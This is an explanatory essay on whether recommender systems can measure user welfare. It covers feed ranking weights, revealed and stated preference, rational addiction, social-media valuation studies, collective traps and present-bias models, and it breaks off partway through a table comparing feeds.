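# Whether user welfare can be measured for recommender systems, and how preference can be told from addiction

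## What recommender systems optimise and what user welfare could mean

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items a user sees, such as posts, videos or products. These systems fill the feeds of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, and suggest films on Netflix and goods on Amazon. Most of them use records of people's past behaviour to predict what a given user will click, watch or share next, and put the likeliest items at the top. Many users say they regret the time they spend this way, even though their behaviour seems to show what they want and perhaps what is good for them. This mismatch is the starting point for the dispute over user welfare, meaning how well a user's life goes for the user.

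A user who spends nine to eleven in the evening on a short-video app, at twenty seconds a clip, sees about 360 of them. For each one, the company logs how long she watched and whether she liked it, shared it, commented or swiped on. The log could be the same whether she wanted exactly this after a hard shift or had meant to ring her sister and went to bed cross with herself.

Even a single viewing is hard to interpret as evidence of preference. In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2026) imagines a user who skips one video and stops at the next for twelve seconds. Brown gives six explanations that fit this record equally well. The user may enjoy such videos and want more. The second video may merely have been eye-catching, and the user may have no preference between the two, prefer the one he skipped, or think both a waste of time and want something else. He may have hated the second video and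 watched it anyway. Or his spouse may have been talking to him, and he never looked at the screen.

### How a feed gets its order

Each company keeps much of its recommender system private, but the designs are alike. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) describes a common four-stage design, pieced together from company blogs, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents.

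The first stage is moderation, in which automated filters remove items that break the law or the platform's rules, or flag them for a lower ranking later. Candidate generation then cuts the remaining items, potentially millions, to about 500 that might interest the user. Speed matters more than precision here, so a platform may use a smaller, cruder version of its main model. In the ranking stage, the main model makes predictions about each candidate, and the platform combines these into a single score and sorts the items from highest to lowest. Re-ranking then adjusts the list as a whole, since the ten highest-scoring clips might all be about the same topic. Instagram's Explore page, for example, lowers the score of successive posts by the same author.

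Real systems don't keep these stages fully separate. In the notes to its published code, X (2026) describes a feed that mixes posts from accounts the user follows with posts from strangers, and that runs some moderation checks after ranking. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walkthrough of the same code, 50 posts remain after scoring and 35 are shown, which leaves room to drop some that fail the later checks.

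The ranking model predicts engagement, which means recorded behaviour on a service, such as clicks, likes, shares, watch time and session length. A company may care about advertising revenue, contented users or even civic goals, but the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) explains that it can't use these to decide which post to show one person at one moment. It can use engagement, because the software gets feedback on every post it shows. The predictions are still rough. On most platforms users engage with fewer than one in a hundred recommended posts, and on TikTok with a little over 5%. The predictions are much more accurate in aggregate than for any one person.

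### The weights

To turn many predictions into one score, platforms add them up with weights. Brown reproduces a simplified formula from Thorburn and colleagues, in which Pr stands for probability and dwell time is the time a user spends looking at an item:

Value = 1 × Pr(like) + 3 × Pr(comment) + 10 × Pr(share) + 4 × (expected dwell time) − 6 × Pr(fake account) − 7 × Pr(low-quality news) − 10 × Pr(clickbait)

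The added terms predict what the user will do, while the subtracted terms estimate what kind of item it is, regardless of what the user does with it. Thorburn and colleagues stress that no real platform optimises for engagement alone.

An example with invented numbers shows how the weights can change the ranking. Suppose two clips have the same expected dwell time, so that term doesn't affect their order. A cooking lesson has a 10% chance of a like, 1% of a comment and 2% of a share, and no chance of being clickbait. A provocation has a 4% chance of a like, 8% of a comment and 3% of a share, with a 2% chance of being clickbait. The lesson scores 0.10 + 0.03 + 0.20 = 0.33, and the provocation ranks above it with 0.04 + 0.24 + 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.38. If the weight of a comment is lowered from 3 to 1, the lesson scores 0.31 and the provocation 0.22, so the lesson ranks first. The order changes because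 someone has judged a comment to be worth less, while every prediction about the user stays the same.

In 2018 Facebook began to rank posts by a score for "meaningful social interactions", with the stated aim of showing people more from friends and family. The score gave a reshare 30 times the weight of a like. According to Narayanan, the company had realised by 2019 that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful content. In 2020 it cut the weight of a reshare to 1.5. It kept the weight of comments high, which he suspects rewarded divisive posts.

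X made a similar correction in 2026. Its former head of product, Nikita Bier, said that predicted replies had been the largest source of "ragebait" in people's feeds, because users reply to what angers them (Engadget, *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*). X responded by raising the weight of a predicted reply from 5 to 20 for original posts between people who follow each other, in effect treating a reply to a friend as better evidence of a good post than a reply to a stranger.

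A weight does not always show how much someone values an action, though. The weights that X released in August 2026 include 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and −234 for a report, according to Business Today's *X reveals what makes posts go viral*. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that these weights multiply predicted probabilities and also make up for how rare an action is. Hardly anyone reports a post, so the predicted chance of a report is tiny and needs a large multiplier to affect the score at all. Readers who quickly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes were therefore mistaken. The weights have also changed since their release. By December the weight for a like was 0.708, according to Mick in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's running commentary on the code.

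Each weight is therefore part bookkeeping and part a judgment about value that more data cannot remove. Some companies use software to find the weights that give the best result on one overriding metric, such as retention, the share of users who come back. The judgment then lies in choosing that metric. The weights also depend on whose interests the ranking serves. *Creator-Side Recommender System* (2025) uses the same kind of weighted sum in a system for content creators, and notes that the weights usually differ from those in a system for viewers.

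### Revealed and stated preference

A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from a person's choices, and a stated preference is one that the person reports when asked. Our user's two hours of watching reveal a preference for the app over whatever else she could have done. If she tells a survey the next morning that she would have liked to stop after twenty minutes, she states a different preference. Some signals have features of both. A tap on "not interested" is an action in the log, but it is also the closest a user can come to stating a preference within the feed.

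Early recommender research used stated preferences as well as behaviour. In 2006 Netflix offered a million-dollar prize for better predictions of the ratings, from one to five stars, that viewers would give films. Social media companies have mostly relied on behaviour instead, because it provides far more data. Narayanan calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, and skips half of the videos, leaves a record of more than half a million videos, and she would never answer that many questions. YouTube's researchers gave the same reason in 2016 for training their model on completed views, which were orders of magnitude more plentiful than thumbs ratings and survey responses. Behavioural data are also available immediately and cost next to nothing to collect.

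Low cost only partly explains the reliance on revealed preferences. In early 2021 Facebook surveyed users about which posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world" and trained a model on the answers, which let it apply these stated preferences to every post. The first version suppressed objectionable posts, but people opened the app less often, so the company deployed a weaker version.

A choice can have many causes. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) object in *Full-Stack Alignment* that revealed preferences lump a person's values together with impulse, social pressure, passing fads and addiction. Stated preferences have weaknesses too, because people forget, flatter themselves and misunderstand questions. Both kinds of preference are at most evidence about welfare, and what they tell us depends on what welfare is.

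### Three theories of well-being

Philosophers usually sort theories of well-being into three families, a division that Derek Parfit made standard in the 1980s.

Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. A hedonist would judge the two-hour evening by adding up how the user felt from minute to minute, including her sour mood at bedtime, and comparing the total with how she would have felt doing something else. Her regret counts because it is unpleasant, and only while it lasts. The usual objection is that someone deceived or drugged into contentment seems to be missing something, however pleasant her days are.

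Desire theorists hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. This fits economists' habit of looking at choices, but it leaves open how to judge the evening. She got each next clip she wanted, but she also wanted to ring her sister and didn't. Many desire theorists respond by counting only the desires a person would keep if they were well informed and thinking clearly, or by giving special weight to second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. On either version, the evening may have gone badly for her even though she got every clip she wanted.

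According to the third theory, some things are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Typical lists include knowledge, friendship, achievement and health. A believer in objective goods would ask what was in the 360 clips and what they replaced. Two hours of carpentry lessons might count in the evening's favour, and two hours of lost sleep against it, even if she felt the same about both. The theory explains why someone might pity a contented person. Its weakness is that whoever writes the list needs some answer to a user who disagrees with it.

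These theories often agree, so people seldom have to choose between them in daily life. They differ on two characters that Brown invents to show that happiness has several dimensions. Rosa is often in a bad mood but finds deep purpose in her work with autistic children. Jamal is a cheerful investment banker whose occasional doubts about his job fade after a few games of pickleball. A hedonist would say that Jamal is doing better. Someone whose list of goods includes achievement or service might well say that Rosa is. A platform that tuned its feed to lift users' moods would be adopting the hedonist's view of welfare.

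### Measuring it, and acting on it

People who argue about user welfare often treat three separate questions as one: what welfare is, whether anyone can measure it, and who may act on the measurement. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026), a paper on software that suggests outings, defines the user's welfare in one line as net utility, which for a restaurant means the enjoyment of the meal minus the cost of getting there. It then proposes two tests that a system could run before making a suggestion: how likely the net utility is to be at least zero, and how the outing compares with the best one the user would have found alone. These tests are sensible for choosing a restaurant, but more accurate estimates will not persuade a critic who thinks that welfare is something other than net utility. A hedonist might be quite sure what welfare is and still doubt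 that logs or surveys can measure it.

Even a perfect measurement of user welfare would not settle who may regulate a feed. In August 2026 a judge refused to block SB 976, a California law that restricts addictive feeds for minors. According to *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026), the ruling treated a personalised feed as a "mirror" of the user's own interests and not as protected speech. Whether a feed is speech affects what a legislature may do about it, but not whether the feed makes a fourteen-year-old's life worse.

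Measuring welfare also requires a comparison, and two effects are often confused. The platform's effect is how a user's evening, or her year, compares with what it would have been without the app. The ranking's effect is how it compares with what it would have been if the same app had shown the same videos in a different order. Researchers might measure the platform's effect by paying a random group of people to stay off the app. To measure the ranking's effect, they would leave everyone on the app and give a random group a different feed. A user might be better off with the app than without it even if its ranking serves her badly, and she might be better off without the app even if its ranking is the best possible.

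There is also no neutral ranking to serve as a baseline, so a claim that "the algorithm" harms or helps people is incomplete without a stated alternative. Narayanan points out that newest-first order, which critics often propose bringing back, is also an algorithm with its own biases, and that Instagram users were missing 70% of the posts in their feeds before the company began ranking them in 2016.

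Platforms mostly study the ranking. In an A/B test, a company gives a random group of users a changed version and tracks, for instance, how many of them open the app each day. Narayanan thinks companies are fairly good at avoiding feeds that engage people for a couple of hours and leave them feeling bad, because those users gradually stop coming back and the test detects the drop. But a user who dislikes her evenings on the app and still returns every night out of habit counts as a success. A/B tests also miss slow effects, since companies can rarely wait six months for a result. When Facebook did wait, it found that sending more notifications raised engagement in the short term and lowered it over a year.

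There are five competing views of user welfare. Many economists hold that users' choices are the best guide to what is good for them, and that outsiders should be slow to overrule those choices. Others start from choice but correct for temptation, often with a model in which each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. Philosophers who stress reflection identify a user's welfare with what she would endorse after thinking it over. Well-being researchers look instead at how people feel and how their lives are going. Some critics hold that nobody should try to turn a user's welfare into a score.

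## The view that choices show what is good for users

Economists who judge welfare by people's choices can accept that people sometimes choose badly, as long as they believe that a survey, a psychologist or a regulator would be a worse guide. If a user watched clips from nine to eleven when she could have called her sister for free, then on this view her choice is the best evidence anyone has of what the evening was worth to her.

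### The case for trusting choices

People have much more reason to be accurate about what they want when they must give up one thing to get another than when they answer a survey. Watching a documentary takes an hour that could be spent on something else, while a person can tell an interviewer that they would like to watch more documentaries without giving up anything, and saying so makes a good impression.

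Outsiders also know less than the person choosing. A user deciding whether to watch clips or call her sister knows how tired she is, how long her sister talks and whether the clips make her laugh. A rule that two hours of clips is too much would suit some people and not others, and whoever wrote it could not tell them apart.

An engineer who works on Netflix's recommender put the case as a challenge in an online discussion. The engineer was certain that people prefer their current Netflix and YouTube recommendations to random ones, and thought the systems already aligned with users' interests in that basic sense, but did not know how anyone would measure alignment beyond that, or tell without a measure whether a change had improved it. Few Netflix users rate what they watch, and controls for customising an app often fail because nobody uses them. If Netflix recommended what people say they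 want and more of them then cancelled, should it conclude that they never really wanted to subscribe? Netflix also earns its money from subscriptions, not hours watched, so it has a reason to offer what people will pay for.

Netflix's own research supports the comparison with random recommendations, at least for viewing. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, fitted a model to the choices of two million users among about 7,000 titles. They estimate that random recommendations would cut engagement by 16%, and that recommending the same popular titles to everyone would cut it by 12%. They also tested whether people watch whatever a company puts in front of them. Recommending a title to an average user triples the chance that she watches it, but this effect explains only about 7% of the difference in viewing between the people who get a recommendation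 and the average user who doesn't. About half of the difference comes from people's existing tastes, and most of the rest comes from aiming recommendations at the people who respond to them most.

In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) explicitly treat a rise in viewing as the key test of whether new recommendations serve users better. They reason that people take up a recommendation only if they prefer it to doing something else. In an experiment with more than 8.5 million people, Netflix froze the recommender for some subscribers for 60 days in early 2025 and gave others every improvement as it arrived. The improvements raised total viewing and moved it from the biggest hits towards moderately popular titles.

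Aridor and colleagues' own model shows where the inference from choices to welfare could fail. In it, each title has a true utility for the user, plus a bonus if Netflix recommends it. The user watches a title when the sum exceeds zero, the value of doing something else. If a title has a true utility of −1 and the bonus is 2, she watches it even though the alternative has a higher true utility. Aridor and colleagues interpret the bonus as the search effort that a recommendation saves, which may well be a real benefit. But if part of the bonus is only the pull of a large picture at the top of the screen, viewing can rise while welfare falls. Zielnicki and colleagues use the same kind of bonus and decline to make precise claims about the value of recommendations to users, because that value depends on how the bonus arises.

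The engineer's comparison also sets a very low standard. Another participant in the discussion replied that they had been trying to turn off YouTube's recommendations, which kept them on the site longer than they wanted. They suggested a different minimum, under which a recommender is aligned if the user is better off with it than without it.

### From choices to a ranking

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson gave a precise form to the idea that behaviour reveals preferences. He set out to rebuild the theory of demand from what people buy and at what prices, without relying on inner satisfaction, which nobody could observe. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals a preference for the first. Samuelson also required her choices to be consistent, so she must not buy the second basket on another occasion when she could have afforded the first.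 Economists now call this condition the weak axiom of revealed preference.

The same condition applies to a page of videos. Suppose a user picks a cooking lesson over football highlights when the page offers only those two. If she picks the football highlights when the page also offers a news report, she breaks the condition, because adding the news report has changed her choice between the other two.

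The weak axiom doesn't rule out every kind of inconsistency. On three pages with two videos each, a user might choose cooking over football, football over news, and news over cooking. She never reverses a choice between the same two videos, but no ranking fits all three choices. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker proposed a stronger condition that rules out such cycles of any length. When a person's choices satisfy it, an observer can rank the options so that she always chooses the highest-ranked one available, as if she were maximising a single quantity.

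A user's choices can be inconsistent, so testing them for consistency is informative. But a user who consistently picked whatever made her miserable would pass the test. Choices that meet the consistency conditions can be used to rank the options, but treating that ranking as a measure of welfare requires a separate premise, that people choose what is good for them.

The method also requires the observer to know what the options were. Price tags help with this in a shop, but in a short-video feed the user chooses between the clip she sees and a next clip she hasn't seen, so the log doesn't contain the options as she understood them. Her tastes must also stay the same from one choice to the next. Yet she might sensibly want football after six cooking lessons, and after a month of nightly scrolling she might want the app more than she did at the start. Economists can allow for these changes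 by letting past consumption affect present preferences.

### Addiction as a consistent plan

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, argued that even strong addictions usually follow from stable preferences and a plan that takes the future into account. They applied the idea to heroin and cigarettes, and also to television, work, religion and jogging. Their argument bears on heavy use that people say they regret, where trusting choices seems hardest to justify.

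In their model, a person's utility at any moment depends on how much she consumes of the addictive good (c), how much she consumes of everything else (y), and a stock (S) that sums up her past consumption of the addictive good:

u = u(y, c, S)

The stock grows with use and fades with time. Leaving aside money that she might spend on speeding up the fading, it changes at the rate

dS/dt = c − δS

where δ is the depreciation rate, the share of the stock that disappears in each period. Suppose that the stock counts hours on an app and loses 10% a day. Someone who watches for two hours every day will approach a stock of 20, at which point the two hours she adds each day just replace the two that fade. After a week off the app, her stock would be a little under 10.

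With a harmful good, a larger stock makes her worse off, and the same amount of use gives her less satisfaction than it once did. It can also raise the extra enjoyment she gets from one more hour, which draws her back. Becker and Murphy call a person potentially addicted if consuming more now leads her to consume more later. In the simplest version of the model, this happens when

(σ + 2δ) × a > b

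Here σ is her discount rate, a is how much a larger stock increases her enjoyment of one more unit, and b is how fast the harm from each addition increases as the stock grows. Impatient people are therefore more prone to addiction, as are people who use a good whose effects fade quickly, because in both cases future harm counts for less in today's decision.

The consumer in the model foresees all of this. Within her budget, she plans her lifetime consumption to maximise the sum of her utility over time, with later utility discounted at the rate σ. She bases her choices on what Becker and Murphy call the full price, which is the market price plus the money value of the future harm. The app is free, but suppose she expects one more hour tonight to do her $3 worth of harm, through lost sleep and a stronger urge to watch tomorrow. She watches only if the hour is worth more than $3 to her.

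In this model, a user has already weighed the harm against the enjoyment for every hour she spends on the app. Even if her use is heavy and harms her, anyone who made her stop would take away more than they gave back. Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi write in *Is Addiction "Rational"?* that if the model is right, governments should regulate addictive goods only to the extent that one person's use harms others.

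Becker and Murphy used the model to explain behaviour that seems to refute it. When an addiction is strong, consumption climbs towards a high level if the stock is above a critical level, and falls to nothing if it is below. A rational person who decides to quit such an addiction therefore stops abruptly, accepting a large loss now for a larger gain later. Critics objected that real addicts are often unhappy. Becker and Murphy replied that divorce, bereavement or the loss of a job often drives people to an addictive good, and that these people would be even unhappier without it. They compared smokers who say they want to quit but can't with single people who say they want to marry but can't. They argued that both will act when they find a way to make the long-term benefit sufficiently larger than the short-term loss.

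The comparison in this last reply is weak, because a single person who wants a partner needs someone else to agree, while a smoker who keeps failing to quit seems to be in conflict with herself. The model rules out that kind of conflict because it assumes that a person makes one plan and keeps to it.

The evidence supports part of the theory. Becker and Murphy point out that cigarette consumption per head in the United States had fallen by 34% eleven years after the Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking, which would be unlikely if smokers ignored the future. The theory also predicts that people will smoke less today if they expect cigarettes to cost more next year. Gruber and Kőszegi found earlier evidence for this prediction very fragile, so they devised a better test using tax rises that American states had passed but not yet brought in. They found that smoking dropped once a state had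 announced the rise.

So smokers look ahead, but someone who sees a tax coming can still have present bias, which leads people to break plans they made in advance. Her heavy use is then no longer a plan she would stand by. Any degree of impatience also counts as rational in the model. Becker and Murphy acknowledge that a person who completely ignored the future would fit their definition, and they ask whether she should be called rational. If she shouldn't, heavy use does some harm that she never weighed. To work out the full downside of an hour on an app tonight, a user would also have to predict how the company will rank her feed next month.

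### Putting a price on a free service

A ranking of options doesn't show how much better one is than another. Economists usually express the difference in money, as consumer surplus, which is the value a person gets from a product beyond what she pays for it. If an app is free, the surplus is its entire value to her, and there is no price from which to infer it. Researchers therefore ask people how much they would have to be paid to give up the app for a time, a sum known as their willingness to accept.

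People might name a high figure, so researchers attach consequences to the answer. In the usual method, the participant states the lowest payment she would take to leave the app, and a computer draws an offer at random. She receives the offer and leaves the app if the offer is at least as high as her figure; otherwise she keeps the app and gets nothing.

Suppose a month of Instagram is worth $50 to her. She does best by saying $50. If she says $80 and the computer offers $60, she misses a deal that would have left her $10 better off. If she says $30 and it offers $40, she gives up something worth $50 for $40.

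Aral, Benzell and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Social Media Network Effects*, surveyed 19,923 American users of four platforms. They used this random-offer method in the first wave. In the second, they gave each person a list of yes-or-no offers and selected one person in a hundred to receive a real offer. On average, people wanted $101 to give up Facebook for a month, $91 for Instagram, $87 for LinkedIn and $78 for X. From these averages, Aral and colleagues calculate that each platform produces between $53 billion and $215 billion of consumer surplus a year in the United States. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in *Digital addiction*, also draw on other studies and put the range at $50 billion to over $300 billion per platform.

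The answers vary in ways that suggest people took the question seriously. Those who spent more time on a platform asked for more money to leave it. People looking for work valued LinkedIn more and Facebook less than others did.

The annual totals are less reliable than the monthly averages because, as Aral and colleagues warn, multiplying one month's value by twelve may overstate the value of a year. A more serious problem is that some of the payment may reflect how hard an app is to leave rather than how good it is to have. A smoker might also demand a large sum to go without cigarettes for a month, partly because the month would be so unpleasant. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2019) provides some evidence of this, since people in its trial valued Facebook less after four weeks off it than they otherwise would have.

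Even so, the sums are large enough to count against the view that social media is simply bad for its users. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song believe that people overuse it, but they stress that someone can use a product more than she would like and still benefit greatly from it.

These sums measure the value of a whole platform, so they can't show how good its ranking is. A field experiment at a large online retailer, which Zielnicki and colleagues identify as the furniture seller Wayfair, tested ranking more directly. The retailer showed some shoppers a personalised ranking and showed all the others a single list of bestsellers. Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov report in *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings* that the personalised ranking led shoppers to search and buy more.

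More sales could just mean the retailer had got better at selling. Donnelly and colleagues therefore built a model of how shoppers search, and used it to work out both what the ranking was designed to achieve and what shoppers gained from it. The retailer gave some weight to its own profit, but personalisation still raised consumer surplus substantially. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* notes that some shoppers gained much more than others. Donnelly and colleagues suggest that a retailer may put customers first because it wants them to come back, which is a good commercial reason.

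This is some of the best evidence for the choice view, but it comes from a favourable setting. People buying a sofa compare prices, spend their own money and have to live with the result. Viewers don't pay for a clip, and a poor choice wastes only twenty seconds of their time, which the platform can still sell to an advertiser. The method also measures the value of the ranking by the choices shoppers make under it. It can therefore show that personalisation helps people get what they choose, but it assumes that those choices are good for them.

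### Motives that a choice does not reveal

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen attacked that assumption in his essay *Rational Fools* (1977). He complained that economists gave each person a single preference ranking and expected it to describe her choices, her interests and her view of what she ought to do. People also act from what he called commitment, which means doing something because they think it is right, even though they expect to be worse off for it. An observer who sees only the choice can't tell commitment from self-interest.

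A user might watch a distressing war report because she feels she ought to know what is happening, or sit through a friend's wedding video because the friend can see who has watched it. Both look the same in the log as clips she enjoyed.

Sen later showed that motives can also lead people to violate the consistency condition. A polite guest takes nothing if only one apple is left in the bowl, but would take one if there were two. Adding the second apple reverses his choice between the first apple and nothing, which violates the weak axiom even though he is not irrational.

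A defender of revealed preference can reply that taking the last apple and taking one of two apples are different acts, so the guest has not contradicted himself. But an observer who doesn't know he is being polite has no reason to treat them as different. And if economists may redefine the options this way whenever a choice looks odd, no behaviour will count as inconsistent.

A better reply is that most viewing, such as watching 360 clips in an evening, has little to do with duty. Sen's argument defeats the claim that being better off simply means getting what one chooses, but choices can still be evidence of what is good for someone. How good that evidence is depends on the setting. A like that a friend will see is weak evidence of enjoyment, because politeness could explain it just as well. What someone watches alone is better evidence of enjoyment, though she may have other reasons to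 regret it.

### A product that its users would rather abolish

Sen's objection concerns what goes on inside a single person, but a person's choices can also depend on what others choose. A student might use TikTok because everyone around her does, and prefer that none of them did. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tried to measure how common this is. They recruited American college students online in the summer of 2023. Their main results cover 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users, with a smaller number of non-users of each.

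The researchers asked each user to value four weeks without the app in three situations. In the simplest, she would give up the app while everyone else kept using it. In another, the researchers would already have asked all the other participating students at her university to give it up in return for payment, and she had to say how much she would want to be paid to join them.

Finally, the researchers asked the student to choose for everyone. She could leave things as they were or have all participating students, including herself, deactivate their accounts, and the researchers would compensate the others. If she chose deactivation, they offered her money to leave the accounts active instead. The amount she turned down showed how much she would pay to have everyone off the app.

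| | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment demanded to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment demanded when the others have been asked to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| Average value placed on everyone leaving | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |
| Share who would pay for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |

The usual measure of an app's value compares using it with being the one person who doesn't. By that measure, both apps are valuable, since 92% of the TikTok users and 86% of the Instagram users wanted money to quit while others stayed. Bursztyn and colleagues instead compare using the app with a world in which nobody has it. Let u(1) be a person's utility when she and the others use a free app, and u(0) her utility when the others use it and she doesn't, with her utility set to zero if nobody uses it. The usual measure is u(1) − u(0), while the value of the app's existence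 is u(1). If being left out is painful, u(0) is negative, and the usual measure overstates what the app does for her.

Taken at face value, the averages for TikTok imply that u(1) is −$24 and u(0) is −$79. The average user is $24 worse off using the app than if it did not exist on campus, but she would be $79 worse off if she alone gave it up. She therefore keeps using it and demands $55, the difference between the two losses, to quit.

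Non-users lose as well. Of those who didn't use TikTok, 83% would pay for everyone else to leave it. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that fear of missing out was the most common reason users gave for staying on an app they wished gone. Among these users, 40% gave that reason for TikTok and 76% for Instagram.

A general dislike of phones or technology companies might have produced the same answers. To check, the researchers ran the experiment on navigation apps such as Google Maps and found that people placed a large positive value on the apps' existence.

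The exact figures are less reliable than the pattern. The researchers never carried out the mass deactivation because they didn't recruit enough students at any university, and participants in the Instagram study had, on average, estimated a 45% chance that it would happen. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users who started the survey agreed to take part in a deactivation study, and those who refused probably liked the apps more. The result for Instagram is also much weaker, since the average value is only slightly negative and the median user valued keeping the app at about $10.

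When asked a simpler question, whether they would prefer a world without the platform, 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users said yes. TikTok therefore did better than Instagram here, though it had done worse when money was at stake. Some of the difference may be because a month without TikTok on campus is not the same as a world without it. By either measure, at least a large minority of users wish the platform they use would go away.

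Someone who thinks choices show what is good for users can accept all of this. Bursztyn and colleagues found the trap by offering people a choice with money attached, and they assume that the students knew what was good for them. Each student picked the better of her two options, without being confused or weak-willed. She would have liked it best if everyone left, but she could not choose that by herself.

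That defence keeps choice as evidence of welfare, but it gives up much of the evidence the view relies on in practice. Platform logs record only the choices people make individually while everyone else stays on the platform, and so do the surveys behind the estimates of $50 billion to over $300 billion a year. Bursztyn and colleagues add that companies can profit from making life worse for people who don't use their products. If an app began telling non-users which of their friends had made plans on it without them, its users would want more money to leave. Its measured consumer surplus would rise even if no user were better off.

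## The view that choices must be corrected for temptation

Bursztyn and colleagues assumed that each student knew which of her options was better for her. That assumption is less plausible for a user who sets a twenty-minute limit on an app in the morning and taps "ignore" when it runs out that night. Her options are the same both times, but she chooses differently, so the two choices can't both show what is best for her. Many economists and computer scientists still try to infer welfare from people's choices, but they discount choices made under temptation, the immediate pull of an item as distinct from the value a person gets from it.

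### Why people break their own plans

The economists O'Donoghue and Rabin describe an unpleasant job that takes seven hours on April 1 or eight hours on April 15. In February, almost everyone would choose April 1 to save an hour. When April 1 arrives, most people are apt to put the job off. This is present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to what happens now.

Economists usually represent present bias with a single number, β, between 0 and 1. In a simple version that Laibson (2018) uses, which leaves out ordinary impatience, a person judges her options at any moment by

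U = u(now) + β × [u(next period) + u(the period after that) + …]

Suppose β is ½, and staying on the app until eleven would give the user 6 units of enjoyment tonight and 10 units of tiredness tomorrow. At breakfast both are in the future, so she halves both, gets 3 − 5 = −2, and sets the limit. At 9.20 the enjoyment is immediate, so she halves only the tiredness, gets 6 − 5 = 1, and overrides the limit. Without present bias, she would get 6 − 10 = −4 at either time and would stop.

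Ordinary impatience doesn't cause this reversal. The consumer in Becker and Murphy's model may care very little about tomorrow, but she discounts every delay at the same rate, so at night she still follows the plan she made at breakfast.

Present bias can also make people do too little of something. In another of Laibson's examples, an effort of e lowers a person's well-being by ½e² at once and raises it by e later. When she plans ahead, she chooses e = 1, where the loss from a little more effort would equal the gain. When the time comes, she counts only half of the later gain and chooses e = ½. For the same reason, a user who means to give her sister an hour on the phone may give her half an hour.

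The lecture slides *Behavioural Economics* summarise an experiment by McClure, Ericson and colleagues that found the pattern over delays of minutes. The researchers offered very thirsty people a choice between juice now and twice as much in five minutes, and 60% took the smaller amount. When both options came twenty minutes later, still five minutes apart, only 30% did.

O'Donoghue and Rabin concede in *Present Bias* (2015) that the model is not literally correct, but argue that it has improved economists' understanding of behaviour in many settings, one of which is similar to a recommender system.

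### Films that people mean to watch

Quickflix, an Australian company, posted DVDs to subscribers, who paid a flat monthly fee to keep three at home for as long as they liked. Each subscriber ranked the films she wanted, and the company posted the next one on her list whenever she returned a disc. Her list showed what she planned to watch, and the order in which she returned the discs roughly showed what she watched first. Few companies have separate records of what customers plan to watch and what they choose.

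Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009), in *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, analysed 101,545 rentals by 4,474 of these customers over four months in 2006. They paid 145 American volunteers to score films on how far each was a "should" film, with long-term benefits, and how far it was a "want" film, with short-term ones. They then used the scores for 500 films, along with genre, age and other details, to estimate scores for the whole library of more than 17,000. *Kokoda Frontline*, an Oscar-winning documentary about the Second World War, ranked as the film people most "should" watch, and *The Story of Ricky*, a violent science-fiction horror film, was at the other end.

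Present bias would lead customers to rent worthy films for later and then watch something else. Milkman and colleagues looked at 11,964 pairs of films that a customer had rented one after the other. Customers returned the pair in reverse order 13.3% of the time when they had rented the worthier film first, and 11.3% of the time when they had rented the more tempting film first. They also held worthy films longer. The researchers predict that the same person would keep *Kokoda Frontline* about a day and a half longer than *Alien vs. Predator*.

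The pattern fits present bias, but the effect is small. Since customers reversed 11.3% of pairs even when the tempting film came first, most reversals must have other causes. Milkman and colleagues think they underestimated the effect, because some customers had finished the first film before the second arrived and so could not reverse the order. They also found that customers rented worthy films less often, which counts against the explanation that people keep such films longer because they like them more. The delay shrank as customers gained experience, which suggests that it was a mistake they were learning to avoid.

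Temptation may well matter more on a phone, where the next clip is a swipe away. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song attribute 31% of social media use to self-control problems.

### A model of a user with two selves

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who notices that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The guest may have loved them and want more, or he may hope the host will put the bowl somewhere else, even though he would empty it again if she refilled it. The platform in their model wants only to make its users happy, not to sell advertising, so any harm it does comes from misreading their behaviour.

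The user in the model sees items one at a time, and two selves share control of her behavior. Her reflective self gets an average value of v from each item while she is still interested. For each item, she also gives up W, the value of what she could be doing instead. After each item, there is a probability q that she still has something to gain by staying. Otherwise, further items are worth nothing to her.

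The user's impulsive self reacts only to the current item. With probability p, the item hooks her and she goes on to the next one, even if her reflective self wants to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. If the item doesn't hook her, her reflective self decides whether to leave.

These probabilities determine how long she stays on average. She wants the first item, has a chance q of wanting a second, a chance q² of wanting a third, and so on. The sum 1 + q + q² + … equals 1/(1−q), and each of these items gives her a net value of v − W. Once she is done, there is a chance p that she watches one unwanted item, a chance p² that she watches a second, and so on, which adds up to p/(1−p). Each item in this overrun brings her nothing and costs her W. So for a user who visits the app,

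expected session length = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

expected welfare = (v−W)/(1−q) − pW/(1−p)

The user decides on reflection whether to open the app. She knows her weakness well enough to predict how a visit will turn out on average, and she stays away if expected welfare is negative.

With W = 1 and v = 2, four feeds compare as follows.

| Feed | q | p | Average session | Welfare |
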